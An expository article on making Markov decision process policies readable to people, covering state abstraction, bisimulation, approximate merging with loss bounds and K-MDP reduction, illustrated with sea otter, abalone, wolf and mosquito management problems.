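# Summarising large state spaces so that people can inspect them

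## Sequential decision problems and the policies people have to read

In a sequential decision problem, someone acts repeatedly on a system that changes partly by chance, and each action affects the choices available later. Examples include setting yearly fishing quotas and treating a chronic illness. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state the system can be in. Ecologists often call the same model and its solution methods stochastic dynamic programming. A laptop can solve an MDP with six thousand states in under an hour, but few people could read through the resulting policy and say whether they agree with it. Researchers in planning and in conservation science have therefore looked for ways to shrink, group or sample a policy so that a person can inspect it.

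### Otters, abalone and the parts of an MDP

Sea otters and northern abalone, a large sea snail, are both endangered in British Columbia, and the otters eat the abalone. Poachers also take abalone. *Setting realistic recovery targets for two interacting endangered species* (2012) combined population models of the two animals and found that it was hard to meet both recovery targets. In the models, otters recovered, but abalone missed their target even when predation and poaching were reduced. With otters present, poaching had to fall by at least half to meet the short-term abalone goal. The problem has since been a test case for readable policies, and it illustrates each part of an MDP.

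A state is a description of the system at one moment. Here it consists of the number of otters and the density of abalone. Both quantities vary continuously, so modellers divide them into levels. An early version of the model, in *Managing Interacting Species* by Chadès, Martin and colleagues, used 20 levels of abalone density, each 0.05 animals per square metre wide, and 10 levels of otter numbers, each a tenth of what the habitat can support. That makes 200 states. The later version has 819.

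The actions are what the manager can do. *Solving K-MDPs* (Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues, 2020) lists four for the 819-state version: introducing otters, enforcing anti-poaching measures (which halves the illegal harvest), controlling otters (which removes those above 60% of carrying capacity), or doing half the enforcement and half the control.

The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the system is in state s′ at the next step if the manager takes action a in state s. These probabilities describe much of the biology. In the model by Chadès and colleagues, an oil spill strikes about once in ten years and kills 20 to 40% of the otters, and unchecked poachers take either 90% or 70% of the largest abalone each year, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and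 action.

The reward r(s, a) measures how good it is to take action a in state s. One scheme of Chadès and colleagues gave 14 points when both species had the status "special concern", 17 when the otters had moved up to "not at risk", and 20 when both had. They rightly called their reward schemes arbitrary, since a single reward for both species fixes how much otters are worth relative to abalone. For that reason, *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (Dujardin and Chadès, 2018) kept a separate reward for each species.

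The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to present ones. Ferrer-Mestres and Chades (2021) used 0.96 in *Solving constrained K-Markov decision processes*, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about 44% as much as the same reward now. According to Marescot, Chapron and colleagues in *Complex decisions made simple*, a primer for ecologists, conservation biologists more often don't discount future rewards.

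In an MDP, the manager always knows the state. Williams and Brown (2022), in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems*, object that managers do not count every animal, and they describe models in which the manager has only a probability for each state. The solutions to these models are no easier to read. In *K-N-MOMDPs*, Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues study problems where the manager sees only part of the state, and they call the resulting graphs too complex for human decision-makers.

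### Policies and their values

A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Two quantities measure how good it is. The value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for a manager who starts in s and follows π throughout. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for a manager who first takes action a in s, whatever π prescribes there, and follows π from then on:

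Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

If π gives one action per state, V(s) is Q(s, π(s)). A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher value in any state. V* and Q* denote the values of an optimal policy, and V*(s) is the largest Q*(s, a) over the actions available in s.

A toy case with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Let abalone density have only two levels, low and high. A year at high density earns 10, a year at low density earns nothing, and γ is 0.8. Under anti-poaching patrols a low population rises to high with probability 0.2, and a high one falls to low with probability 0.05. If the manager always patrols, the values must satisfy

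V(low) = 0 + 0.8 × [0.8 × V(low) + 0.2 × V(high)]

V(high) = 10 + 0.8 × [0.05 × V(low) + 0.95 × V(high)]

and the solution is V(low) = 20 and V(high) = 45. Suppose now that the manager spends one year controlling otters and then goes back to patrolling. In that year a low population rises with probability only 0.1, so Q(low, control) = 0.8 × [0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 45] = 18. The detour costs 2. At high density, if control doubles the chance of a fall to 0.1, Q(high, control) = 10 + 0.8 × [0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 45] = 44, and the detour costs 1. Patrolling wins in both states, so with these two actions it is the optimal policy.

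Two states make a policy that fits in a sentence. The trouble starts when the description of the system needs more detail.

### How the number of states grows

Every combination of levels is a separate state, so a system described by n variables with m levels each has m^n states. If the variables have different numbers of levels, the count is the product of those numbers, so the early otter model had 20 × 10 = 200 states. Adding water temperature in ten levels to the 819-state version would give 8,190 states, and the policy would need an action for each. Measuring more finely also adds states, and doubling the levels of every variable multiplies the count by 2^n.

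The problems in the conservation literature are small by the standards of computer science, but they still have thousands of states. A wolf-culling problem that Ferrer-Mestres and Chades studied has 2,000 states, although its only variable is the number of wolves. A nature-reserve problem in *Windowed A-K-MDP* (Yang, Cho and Chades, 2026) has 2,187, the number that seven three-level variables would give. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues also studied an invasive mosquito on three islands in the Torres Strait, north of Australia. Recording whether each island is infested would take only eight states, but the problem has 6,097, presumably because treatments of different lengths overlap and the state must record which are still running. Earlier work had modelled up to 17 islands, though a standard computer cannot solve the problem for more than 13.

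When a plan has a fixed end, the best action in a state may change as the end approaches, so a full policy lists an action for each state at each step. Dujardin and Chadès describe the otter problem with yearly decisions over 20 years, so a full policy for its 819 states has 16,380 entries.

### Tables, graphs and their size

The simplest way to present a policy is a look-up table with one row per state. For the otters, that is 819 rows, or about sixteen pages at fifty rows a page. A reader can easily find a state and read off its action, but can't easily see the pattern across sixteen pages. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) describes the same problem with a related kind of policy, where large action tables hide what the policy is for.

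A policy graph also shows where the actions lead. Each node is a state, and each arrow is a transition that can occur under the policy, usually labelled with the action and the transition's probability. Since the policy fixes one action per state, each node has at most one arrow to every node, including itself, so a graph of |S| states has at most |S|² arrows.

| Problem | States (table rows) | Most arrows possible in the policy graph |
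|---|---|---|
| Otters and abalone, reduced to ten states | 10 | 100 |
| Otters and abalone, early version | 200 | 40,000 |
| Otters and abalone | 819 | 670,761 |
| Wolf culling | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Nature reserve | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| Mosquitoes on three islands | 6,097 | 37,173,409 |

Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues give a different bound, 2 to the power |S|, which has 247 digits for 819 states. This is the number of different sets that 819 states can form, and so the number of possible sets of successors for a single node. It is far too high as a bound on the number of arrows. Their comparison still holds after the correction, since the upper bound for the full graph is about 6,700 times the upper bound for ten states.

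Real graphs have far fewer arrows than the maximum, because a population can seldom reach every other level within a year. If each otter state had twenty possible successors, the graph would have 16,380 arrows. Drawing only the most likely successor of each state would leave at most 819. Even so, Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues' slides for *Solving K-MDPs* show the 819-state policy graph under the heading "A non-interpretable policy".

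How easily people can read a policy depends on the number of variables as well as the number of states. A policy over one ordered variable may reduce to a threshold, however finely the modeller divides the variable. *Which States Matter?* gives such a rule for a related problem with sea otters alone: reintroduce otters while the population is small, and reduce oil-spill damage once it exceeds 497 animals. A policy over two variables can be shown as a coloured chart. With more variables, the chart has too few axes, and listing the variables separately helps only while there are few of them. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues report that with more than ten variables, policies written in terms of the variables became too complex for the experts they worked with.

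### Who has to read a policy

In conservation and much of health care, the output of an MDP is advice that an expert decides whether to take, whereas a robot executes its policy without anyone having to read it. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021), for instance, deals with policies that assign treatments to health conditions when doctors have to ration ventilators. Both the clinician who follows such a policy and the hospital that adopted it have to be able to defend it.

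People who build these models say that policies nobody can understand mostly go unused. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues write that MDP solutions "are rarely applied" in their field and that experts were puzzled by the ones they saw. *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming* states that solutions that are hard to interpret are unlikely to be applied. Ferrer-Mestres and Chades add that people generally do not look for optimal solutions and instead use simple strategies they understand well. Yang and colleagues note that somebody can also simplify the policy ad hoc to make it acceptable. This may reduce the policy's value by an amount nobody has measured.

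This is testimony from modellers, none of whom measured how often managers reject a policy because they cannot read it. Marescot and colleagues attribute the slow uptake among ecologists to other causes: the mathematics and programming the method requires, and the lack of introductory material. Both explanations may well be true, but they call for different remedies, because better introductory material would not shorten a table of 819 rows.

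### Model, policy and behaviour

"Summarising an MDP" can mean describing any of three things, and a reader who takes one for another will draw wrong conclusions.

The model describes how the world works through states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. It covers every action in every state, including poor choices. The otter problem has 819 states and four actions, so its model has up to 4 × 819 × 819 = 2,683,044 transition probabilities. The policy assigns one action to each state, so it has 819 entries. The behaviour is what happens when somebody follows the policy from a given start. It consists of trajectories, which are recorded or simulated sequences of states and actions. One policy produces many different trajectories because chance affects each step.

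The early otter study shows how much descriptions of the behaviour, the policy and the model can differ. Chadès and colleagues started their simulations with no otters and with abalone under pressure from poaching. The available measures were reintroducing otters and enforcing anti-poaching. Under two of the three assumptions about predation, the best course was to introduce otters at once and enforce anti-poaching from then on. That sentence fully describes the behaviour but describes the policy poorly, because the policy also covers states the simulations never visited. A manager whose bay already holds three hundred otters could not safely rely on it. It also leaves out the model. Under the third assumption, in which predation depends only on the number of otters, the best course was to protect abalone for 10 or 15 years before introducing otters. To understand why the advice is to introduce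 otters immediately, a manager has to look at the predation assumption, which a list of actions does not include.

A policy also specifies actions for states that the system may never reach. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues point out that two states in the ten-state version of the problem cannot occur if the system starts with few abalone and no otters. Someone who wants to know what will happen can leave those two out of the drawing, but an auditor who worries that the starting count is wrong should probably keep them.

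### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

There are two ways to make a policy understandable. One is to require the solution itself to be readable, for example by allowing only policies with few states or short sets of rules. The other is to compute the best policy without that requirement and explain it afterwards. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues call the first an "explainability" problem and the second an "explanation" problem.

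*SPOT* (2025) favours the first route, arguing that explanations added afterwards can be incomplete or misleading. It uses decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests that end in an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that a person can work through a small tree by hand in reasonable time and understand each part separately. These criteria are useful because one can test a policy against them. The 819-row table meets the first, if looking up a row counts as working by hand, and arguably the second, but it still gives the reader no overview.

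With the first approach, the best readable policy may be worse than the best policy, meaning that V is lower in some states. An explanation added afterwards leaves the policy and its value unchanged, but the reader then checks a description instead of the policy the manager follows, and the two can disagree in states the description doesn't cover. Some methods avoid both problems. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* rewrites action tables as trees that prescribe exactly the same actions. Because the rewriting is exact, a policy with many exceptions will need a long tree.

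## Merging states: exact and approximate abstraction

Most methods for shortening a policy begin by merging states. A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each original state to a group, called an abstract state, which becomes a single state in a smaller model. If φ puts otter populations at 40% and 50% of carrying capacity in the same group, a policy π_φ for the smaller model must prescribe the same action for both. To use π_φ, a manager finds the current state's group and takes that group's action, so the policy for the original states is π(s) = π_φ(φ(s)).

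One abstraction is finer than another, and the other coarser, if it separates every pair of states that the other separates. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) prove in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that if one abstraction allows a strictly better policy than another, the first separates two states that the second merges, and the better policy treats those two states differently. Merging states that can share an optimal action therefore still allows an optimal policy.

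*Realizable Abstractions* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what "abstraction" means for MDPs, and that it can refer to a division of the states into groups, to bottleneck states, to subtasks or to whole models. Of these, grouping the states is the one that shortens a policy. The groups may come from calculated values, as they do below, or from concepts that people already use, such as "few otters".

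### Four conditions for merging

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, arranged earlier proposals in a hierarchy, which the same three researchers summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The strictest condition is bisimulation, an idea from the study of concurrent computer systems that Dean and Givan applied to MDPs in 1997. Two states s₁ and s₂ meet it if, for every action a and every group k,

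r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a) and Σ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ T(s₂, a, s′), with both sums over the states s′ in k.

The two states may lead to different original states, as long as they reach each group with the same probability. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) describes a grid where states can be merged exactly. An agent can move left, right or up, and only the top row gives a reward. The column never matters, so each row can become a single state. A grid ten squares high and four wide shrinks from 40 states to ten, and one a million wide would also shrink to ten.

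The other three conditions compare the solution of the problem instead of its description.

| States may merge if they have the same | What the group preserves | What the group discards |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to each group | The one-step behaviour of the model | Details that never affect rewards |
| Optimal action values, Q*(s, a) for every a | The worth of each action, given optimal choices afterwards | Where each action leads |
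| Optimal action and optimal value | The best action and its worth | How bad the other actions are |
| Optimal action | The best action | How much is at stake |

Each condition implies the next, so the groups can only get larger down the table. (The full hierarchy has a fifth condition between the first two, equal action values under every policy.) In an example by Walsh and colleagues, an agent walks on a grid and can also change a colour and advance a counter. The counter affects nothing that matters. The colour affects only the penalty for changing it, and an optimal agent never changes it. With ten colours and ten counts, the original problem has a hundred copies of each grid position. Merging on optimal action values leaves ten copies, one per colour, because the colour alters the value of a bad action. Merging on the optimal action and value ignores both the colour and the counter,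 which leaves one copy.

Under the first three conditions, an optimal policy for the merged model is also optimal in the original problem. Under the last it may not be, as the toy abalone problem with two densities shows. Patrolling is best at both low and high density, so this condition allows them to be merged into one state. Every action then leads back to that state, so the merged model omits the advantage of patrolling, which is that it leads to high density more often. If controlling otters also earns an extra 0.1 a year, patrolling remains optimal in the original problem, with values of 20 from low density and 45 from high density. In the one-state model, however, controlling otters looks better because it earns 0.1 more each year. A manager who controls otters every year gets only 11.6 from low density and 39.4 from high density, so the gap, the largest loss over all states, is 8.4.

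The loss here comes from solving the merged model. A single group still allows the policy "always patrol", and a manager who copied that action from the original solution would lose nothing.

Only bisimulation can be checked from the model alone. The other conditions require the optimal values, so the modeller has to solve the original problem first. Abel and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of merging states to save computation. This requirement matters less to someone who already has a solution and wants to explain it. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says that an abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn and construct, and reduce planning or learning time. None of these criteria concerns a human reader, and the guarantees that follow cover only performance.

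### Tolerances and bins

Exact equality between states is rare outside regular grids. Abel and colleagues generated random problems with 100 states and three actions, in which each action led to one of two randomly chosen states with equal probability. No two states had identical optimal action values, so exact merging could not combine any of them.

Their remedy is a tolerance, ε. Two states may share a group only if, for every action a,

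|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε.

Bisimulation also has a tolerant version, in which the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each group may differ by up to ε. Two other versions compare the proportions between a state's action values, so states can merge when the proportions are similar even if the values differ in size. The loss bounds for these two versions also require the totals to be close, which limits how much the sizes can differ.

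The same tolerance can allow several different groupings of states. Suppose three states have values of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1 for one action and agree on every other action. With ε = 0.7, the first and second may merge, and so may the second and third, but the first and third may not, because they differ by 0.9. This similarity is not transitive, so the modeller must choose between the groups {0.2, 0.9} and {1.1} and the groups {0.2} and {0.9, 1.1}. Abel and colleagues added states to groups greedily, one at a time, and shuffled the order between trials because it affected the result. Deciding whether a given number of groups is enough is hard in general. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues show that it amounts to deciding whether a graph can be covered with that many cliques, which are sets of nodes all connected to each other, and this problem is NP-complete.

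Bins remove the ambiguity. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues credit them to a 2018 paper by Abel, Arumugam and two co-authors. The modeller chooses a width d, divides each action value by d and rounds up. States merge if they get the same whole number for every action:

⌈Q*(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q*(s₂, a)/d⌉.

With d = 1, the values 0.2 and 0.9 fall in the first bin and 1.1 in the second. Sharing a bin is transitive, so each width gives exactly one grouping, which a computer can find in one pass through the states. But the bin edges are arbitrary, so the bins separate 0.9 from 1.1, which are only 0.2 apart, and merge 0.2 with 0.9, which are 0.7 apart.

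Wider bins don't always give fewer groups. At a width of 0.4, the values 0.9 and 1.1 share the bin from 0.8 to 1.2, and the three states form two groups. At 0.5, an edge at 1.0 separates them, and there are three groups. At 0.6 they share a bin again. Yang and colleagues showed in September 2026 that this can happen with only two states. Values of 2 and 3 merge at a width of 1.5, separate at 2 and merge again at 3. Changing the width can also change which states are grouped together. With values of 3, 5 and 8, a width of 2.5 groups 3 with 5, while a width of 4 groups 5 with 8.

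A search for a width that gives at most K groups can miss a better grouping if it assumes that the number of groups falls steadily as the width grows. Yang and colleagues also show how to avoid this. The grouping can change only at widths equal to some state's value divided by a whole number, so a computer can list every grouping within a given range of widths.

### A bound on the lost value

Merging on similar action values comes with a worst-case guarantee. Abel and colleagues prove that if the optimal action values within each group differ by at most ε, then in every state s

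V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where π is the policy computed from the merged model. The right-hand side is therefore a bound on the gap.

The proof first bounds the error in the merged model's action values. The merged model replaces each state's rewards and transitions with averages over its group. An average of numbers that lie within ε of each other is within ε of each of them, so averaging once shifts an action value by at most ε. The model averages again at the next step, where the error is multiplied by γ, and so on. The total error is therefore at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). To make this rigorous, Abel and colleagues consider a process that follows the merged model for T steps and the original model afterwards, and then let T grow.

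The merged model may overestimate the value of one action by up to ε/(1 − γ) and underestimate that of the best action by the same amount. The action it ranks first is therefore worse than the best by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A manager who follows the merged policy may make a mistake of this size at every step. Adding up the discounted mistakes multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound. The bound also holds for bins, with d in place of ε, because two values in the same bin differ by less than d.

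Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues state the bound as 2εRmax/(1 − γ)², where Rmax is the largest possible reward. Abel and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so Rmax is 1 in their setting and the two versions agree. On other scales the extra factor is a mistake, provided ε is in the same units as the rewards. The proof never uses Rmax, and including it makes the bound scale incorrectly when the units change. If a modeller counts rewards in hundreds instead of ones, the tolerance and the true loss both become 100 times smaller, but the bound with the extra factor becomes 10,000 times smaller. The extra factor only makes the bound looser than necessary when Rmax is above 1, but it can make the bound too low when Rmax is below 1.

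Even the correct bound is often too loose to use. Suppose rewards go up to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.96, as in Ferrer-Mestres and Chades. No value can then exceed 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. A tolerance ε of 0.1 is less than half a per cent of that maximum, but it gives a bound of 0.2/0.0016 = 125, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 25. The bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.02 here. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the largest possible value, ε would have to be 0.0002.

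Merging states with similar rewards and transitions has a weaker guarantee, because small errors in the transition probabilities add up over the possible destinations. Abel and colleagues' bound for this case grows with the number of original states. For 819 states and γ = 0.96, it is informative only if the tolerance ε is below about one in a million. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) quotes a tighter bound that depends on the number of groups instead. With ten groups, an ε of 0.002 is just small enough for this bound to be informative.

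In experiments, the losses were much smaller than the bound allows. Abel and colleagues merged states with similar action values in a taxi-driving problem with γ = 0.95, where no value can exceed 20. At a tolerance of 0.02, the bound permits a loss of 16, but the merged policy lost nothing. Beyond about 0.025, its value fell sharply. They argued that merging had removed information the taxi needed to reach its goal, and it earned no reward unless it got there. In the random problems, which have many near-optimal policies, the value declined gradually.

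However, these experiments measured the value from one starting state, whereas the bound covers every starting state, so a large loss elsewhere would have gone unnoticed. Yang and colleagues measure the loss in the worst state, arguing that an average could hide a large loss in a rare but critical state.

### Averaging the members of a group

To compute a policy for the groups, the modeller needs rewards and transition probabilities for them. The usual method gives each state s a weight ω(s), with the weights in each group adding up to 1, and takes averages:

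r_φ(k, a) = Σ ω(s) r(s, a), with the sum over the states s in group k

T_φ(k, a, k′) = Σ ω(s) Σ T(s, a, s′), with the sums over s in k and s′ in k′.

Suppose a group contains two low abalone densities. Under patrols, the higher one rises to "high" with probability 0.2 and the lower one never does. Equal weights give the group a probability of 0.1, which is wrong for both. If the population spends nine years out of ten at the higher density, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 describe the long run better and give 0.18. But these frequencies depend on the policy, which the modeller has not yet computed. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use equal weights, as do Abel and colleagues in their experiments. Under exact bisimulation, the choice of weights makes no difference, because all members of a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.

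One can also keep the range, here 0 to 0.2, instead of the average, and calculate a pessimistic and an optimistic value for each group. Abel and colleagues trace this approach to Dean and co-workers, who called the result a bounded MDP. Readers can then see how much uncertainty the merging has introduced, but they have two numbers to read for each group instead of one.

Splitting groups more finely does not reliably reduce the errors. In deterministic planning problems, a finer abstraction can only improve the lower bound that the merged model provides. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues expected the same in MDPs but found cases where it fails, which they describe in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*.

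Averaging also undermines a published guarantee. The rule that performed best for Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues merges states if they share an optimal action and their optimal values fall in the same bin. They write that the bound for binned action values extends to this rule, but do not give the proof. The argument above does not cover this rule, because it requires each action's value to be similar across the states in a group, and the rule restricts only the best action.

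A counterexample needs a large group with one unusual member. Suppose rewards go up to 1, γ is 0.5 and the bins are 0.01 wide, so that the supposed bound is 0.08. A group of 200 states shares a best action worth 0.251, which leads to a state that stays unmerged. A second action is worth 0.2505 in 199 of them and nothing in the last. In the 199 states, the second action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0.501. The bins merge that state with another worth 0.509, so in the merged model the action leads to a state worth 0.505 and appears to be worth 0.2525. Its average over all 200 states is then 0.2512, slightly more than the 0.251 of the best action. The merged policy therefore takes the second action everywhere and loses 0.251 in the unusual state, about three times the bound.

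This kind of loss is avoidable. All states in such a group have the same optimal action, so a policy that copies that action to the group has a gap of zero. Any loss under this merging rule comes from solving the averaged model for a new policy. However, a reader who checks the copied policy against the merged model's rewards and probabilities may find that another action looks better in that model.

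### When the next state depends on history

Merging states can also break the Markov assumption. Vereecken and colleagues use an example with five states, called 1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4. In state 1, action a leads to 2a and action b leads to 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to 3 with a reward of 0, and from 2b to 4 with a reward of 1.

Merging 2a and 2b into a single state, 2, breaks the Markov property. Taking action a in state 2 always leads to state 3 if the manager took a in state 1, and never does if the manager took b. The probabilities of the next state now depend on the earlier action as well as the present state and action.

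With equal weights, the averaged model gives a probability of 0.5 for reaching state 3 and an expected reward of 0.5. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues describe such a model as not Markovian, while Vereecken and colleagues call it a valid MDP. Both are right, in that the averaged numbers define an MDP that standard methods can solve, but the real process, seen through the groups, does not follow it. Someone who traces action a twice through a drawing of the averaged model would put the chance of ending in state 3 at one half, but the real process always ends there.

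Merging states can break the Markov property without losing value. Suppose action a earned the same reward in 2a and 2b, states 3 and 4 were equally valuable, and the other actions matched as well. States 2a and 2b would then have the same optimal action values, so merging them would preserve an optimal policy, although the next state would still depend on history. Merging on action values discards information about where the actions lead, so a manager can use the result to decide what to do but can be misled about what will happen.

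A faithful treatment would use a partially observable MDP, in which the manager sees only the group and has to infer the state from past groups and actions. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues acknowledge this but treat the merged model as an ordinary MDP and test the resulting policy on the original problem. The test is essential because, as Starre and colleagues point out, a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad in a partially observable problem. Exact bisimulation rules this out because the merged process remains an MDP, and when the match is only approximate, the loss is still bounded.

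Starre and colleagues found a further difficulty in estimating transition probabilities from records that name only the group. Standard formulas for how much data is enough assume independent observations. Using a problem with four states in three groups, they show that two successive observations of the same group can be dependent, because where the system went the first time affects which member of the group it returns to. They restore a guarantee by using inequalities for martingales, which allow each observation to depend on earlier ones. A survey that records abalone density only as "low" or "high" could produce dependent observations of this kind.

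Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of what an exact match preserves. They compare two ways to get from a state to the next group. The first is to take a step in the original model and then look up the new state's group. The second is to look up the current state's group and then take a step in the smaller model. If both always give the same probabilities, and each group has the same observations as its members, then value functions, safety properties and bisimulation relations carry over between the models. Any smaller model that merges 2a and 2b fails this test, because action a would have to lead from state 2 to state 3 with both probability 1 and probability 0. Zhang and colleagues call the requirement "deliberately strong" and note that practical methods often pursue several weaker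 aims at once, which makes it hard to tell what each requirement contributes.

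## Reducing a model to a fixed number of states

A modeller who merges states within a tolerance, as Abel and colleagues did, does not know in advance how many groups will remain. This is acceptable when the aim is to save computing time, because 300 states are nearly as good as 290. But a person who can follow a drawing of ten states cannot use one with 300, even if the grouping loses very little value. In 2020 Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues therefore had the modeller first fix K, the largest number of states the reader can follow, and then look for the grouping into at most K states that loses the least value.

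They call the reduced model a K-MDP. It keeps the original actions and discount factor, and its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over each group. If π_φ is the optimal policy of the model that a grouping φ produces, the K-MDP problem is to find

gap* = min over φ [ max over s ( V*(s) − V^π_φ(s) ) ], where φ may have at most K groups.

V^π_φ(s) measures the policy's performance in the original problem, so performance in the reduced model doesn't affect it. Trying every grouping is infeasible because 819 otter states can be divided into ten groups in about 3 × 10^812 ways.

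A modeller can also leave both quantities open. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) describes a problem in which a planner chooses the grouping and its policy together, balancing performance against the complexity of the representation. A fixed K is easier to explain to a manager, but someone has to choose it. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues left tests with experts to future work, so their K values of 5 and 10 are based on judgement.

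### Five ways to choose the groups

Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues proposed five algorithms, all of which start from the optimal values, so the modeller has to solve the original problem first. In the slides for the paper, they wrote that they were "not trying to solve large MDPs". Once an algorithm has chosen the groups, the modeller solves the averaged model and tests its policy on the original problem.

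The clique method searches over the tolerance ε on action values. For a given ε, an integer program checks whether K cliques can cover the graph whose edges join states that may share a group. The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each pairing of a state with a group, and another for whether each group is in use. If the program has a solution, the algorithm tries a smaller ε, and otherwise a larger one, halving the remaining range each time. This binary search works because raising ε only adds edges. But with 500 states and K = 50, the program has 25,050 variables and about 6.3 million constraints, and beyond 500 states it needed more than the 16 GB of memory available.

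Q-binning instead sorts the action values into bins, using a binary search to find the smallest bin width d that leaves at most K groups. For the otters, where the highest action value is about 10.7, finding d to within 0.0001 takes 17 passes through the states.

Best-action binning runs the same search, but merges states that share an optimal action and a bin for their optimal value V*.

The k-means++ method treats each state's list of action values as a point in space. It chooses K centres, partly at random, and moves them to reduce the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It gives no guarantee about how much value is lost. Greedy merging runs the greedy procedure of Abel and colleagues repeatedly, using binary search to choose ε.

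Four states with invented action values show why the choice matters.

| State | Value of patrolling | Value of controlling otters | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | Patrol |
| 2 | 9 | 8.5 | Patrol |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | Control |
| 4 | 5.5 | 9 | Control |

With K = 2, the clique method groups states 1, 2 and 3 and leaves 4 alone, which needs a tolerance of 2. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 would need 2.5, because patrolling is worth 8 in state 3 and 5.5 in state 4. Q-binning starts with a width of 5, which gives one group. A width of 2.5 then gives {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and 1.25 gives three groups, so the search ends up back at 2.5. Greedy merging produces the same grouping. K-means++ does too if it finds the lowest total distance, but from some random starts it stops at {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

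No single action is best in states 1, 2 and 3. Patrolling in all three loses at least 1 in state 3, and controlling otters in all three loses at least 2 in state 1. Best-action binning forms {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which allows the optimal policy. The large difference between states 3 and 4 concerns patrolling, which is a mistake in both, so it doesn't affect a manager who acts well.

### Losses on random problems, otters and wolves

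Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues first compared the algorithms on randomly generated problems with 1,000 to 5,000 states, reducing each to between half and a hundredth of its size. Best-action binning lost nothing at any size, and k-means++ generally came second. The highest average loss among Q-binning, k-means++ and greedy merging was 4.3%.

These problems are probably easy for any method. Every action could lead to every state, so the future looks much the same wherever a manager acts, and averaging over a group loses little. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues also report zero loss for best-action binning at K = 10 in problems with 1,000 states and 50 actions. This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which needs at least one group for each action that is optimal somewhere. Either at most ten of the 50 actions were ever optimal, which would be odd in a random problem, or the result has some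 other explanation. They don't comment on it.

In a separate test on problems with 100 to 500 states and ten actions, the clique method lost between 3.0% and 8.5%. When K was half the number of states, it did worse than all four other methods, including greedy merging, which searches far less thoroughly for the same kind of group. The clique method finds nearly the smallest workable tolerance, and so nearly the lowest bound on the loss, but the loss can rise even as the bound falls. Its integer program also uses as few groups as the tolerance permits, so it may merge states that it could have kept separate without exceeding K groups.

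The otter and abalone problem has more structure. With ten groups, best-action binning gave a gap of just under 2.8%, and Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues found the resulting policy consistent with the original. The 2024 preprint *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming* reports a reduction to five states with a loss of about 1%. For the wolf-culling problem, Ferrer-Mestres and Chades reduced 2,000 states to nine with no loss. Each of the nine groups was an unbroken range of wolf population sizes, so a manager can write the policy as a list of thresholds.

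### Mosquitoes, and too many good actions

The mosquito problem on three islands has 6,097 states and 17 actions, which differ in the place, strength and length of treatment. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues report these gaps, in per cent:

| K | k-means++ | Q-binning | Greedy merging | Best-action binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,878 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2,032 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 1,219 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
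| 610 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| 102 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 97.8 | 97.8 | no gap given | no solution |

Solving the original problem took 2,925 seconds, and building and solving the 102-state version took another 91. The reduction needs the original solution, so it saves no time and can't help with larger networks of islands that nobody can solve.

Best-action binning fails at K = 10 because states with different optimal actions never share a group, however wide the bins. There are therefore at least as many groups as distinct optimal actions, and the optimal policy for the mosquitoes presumably uses more than ten of the 17 actions.

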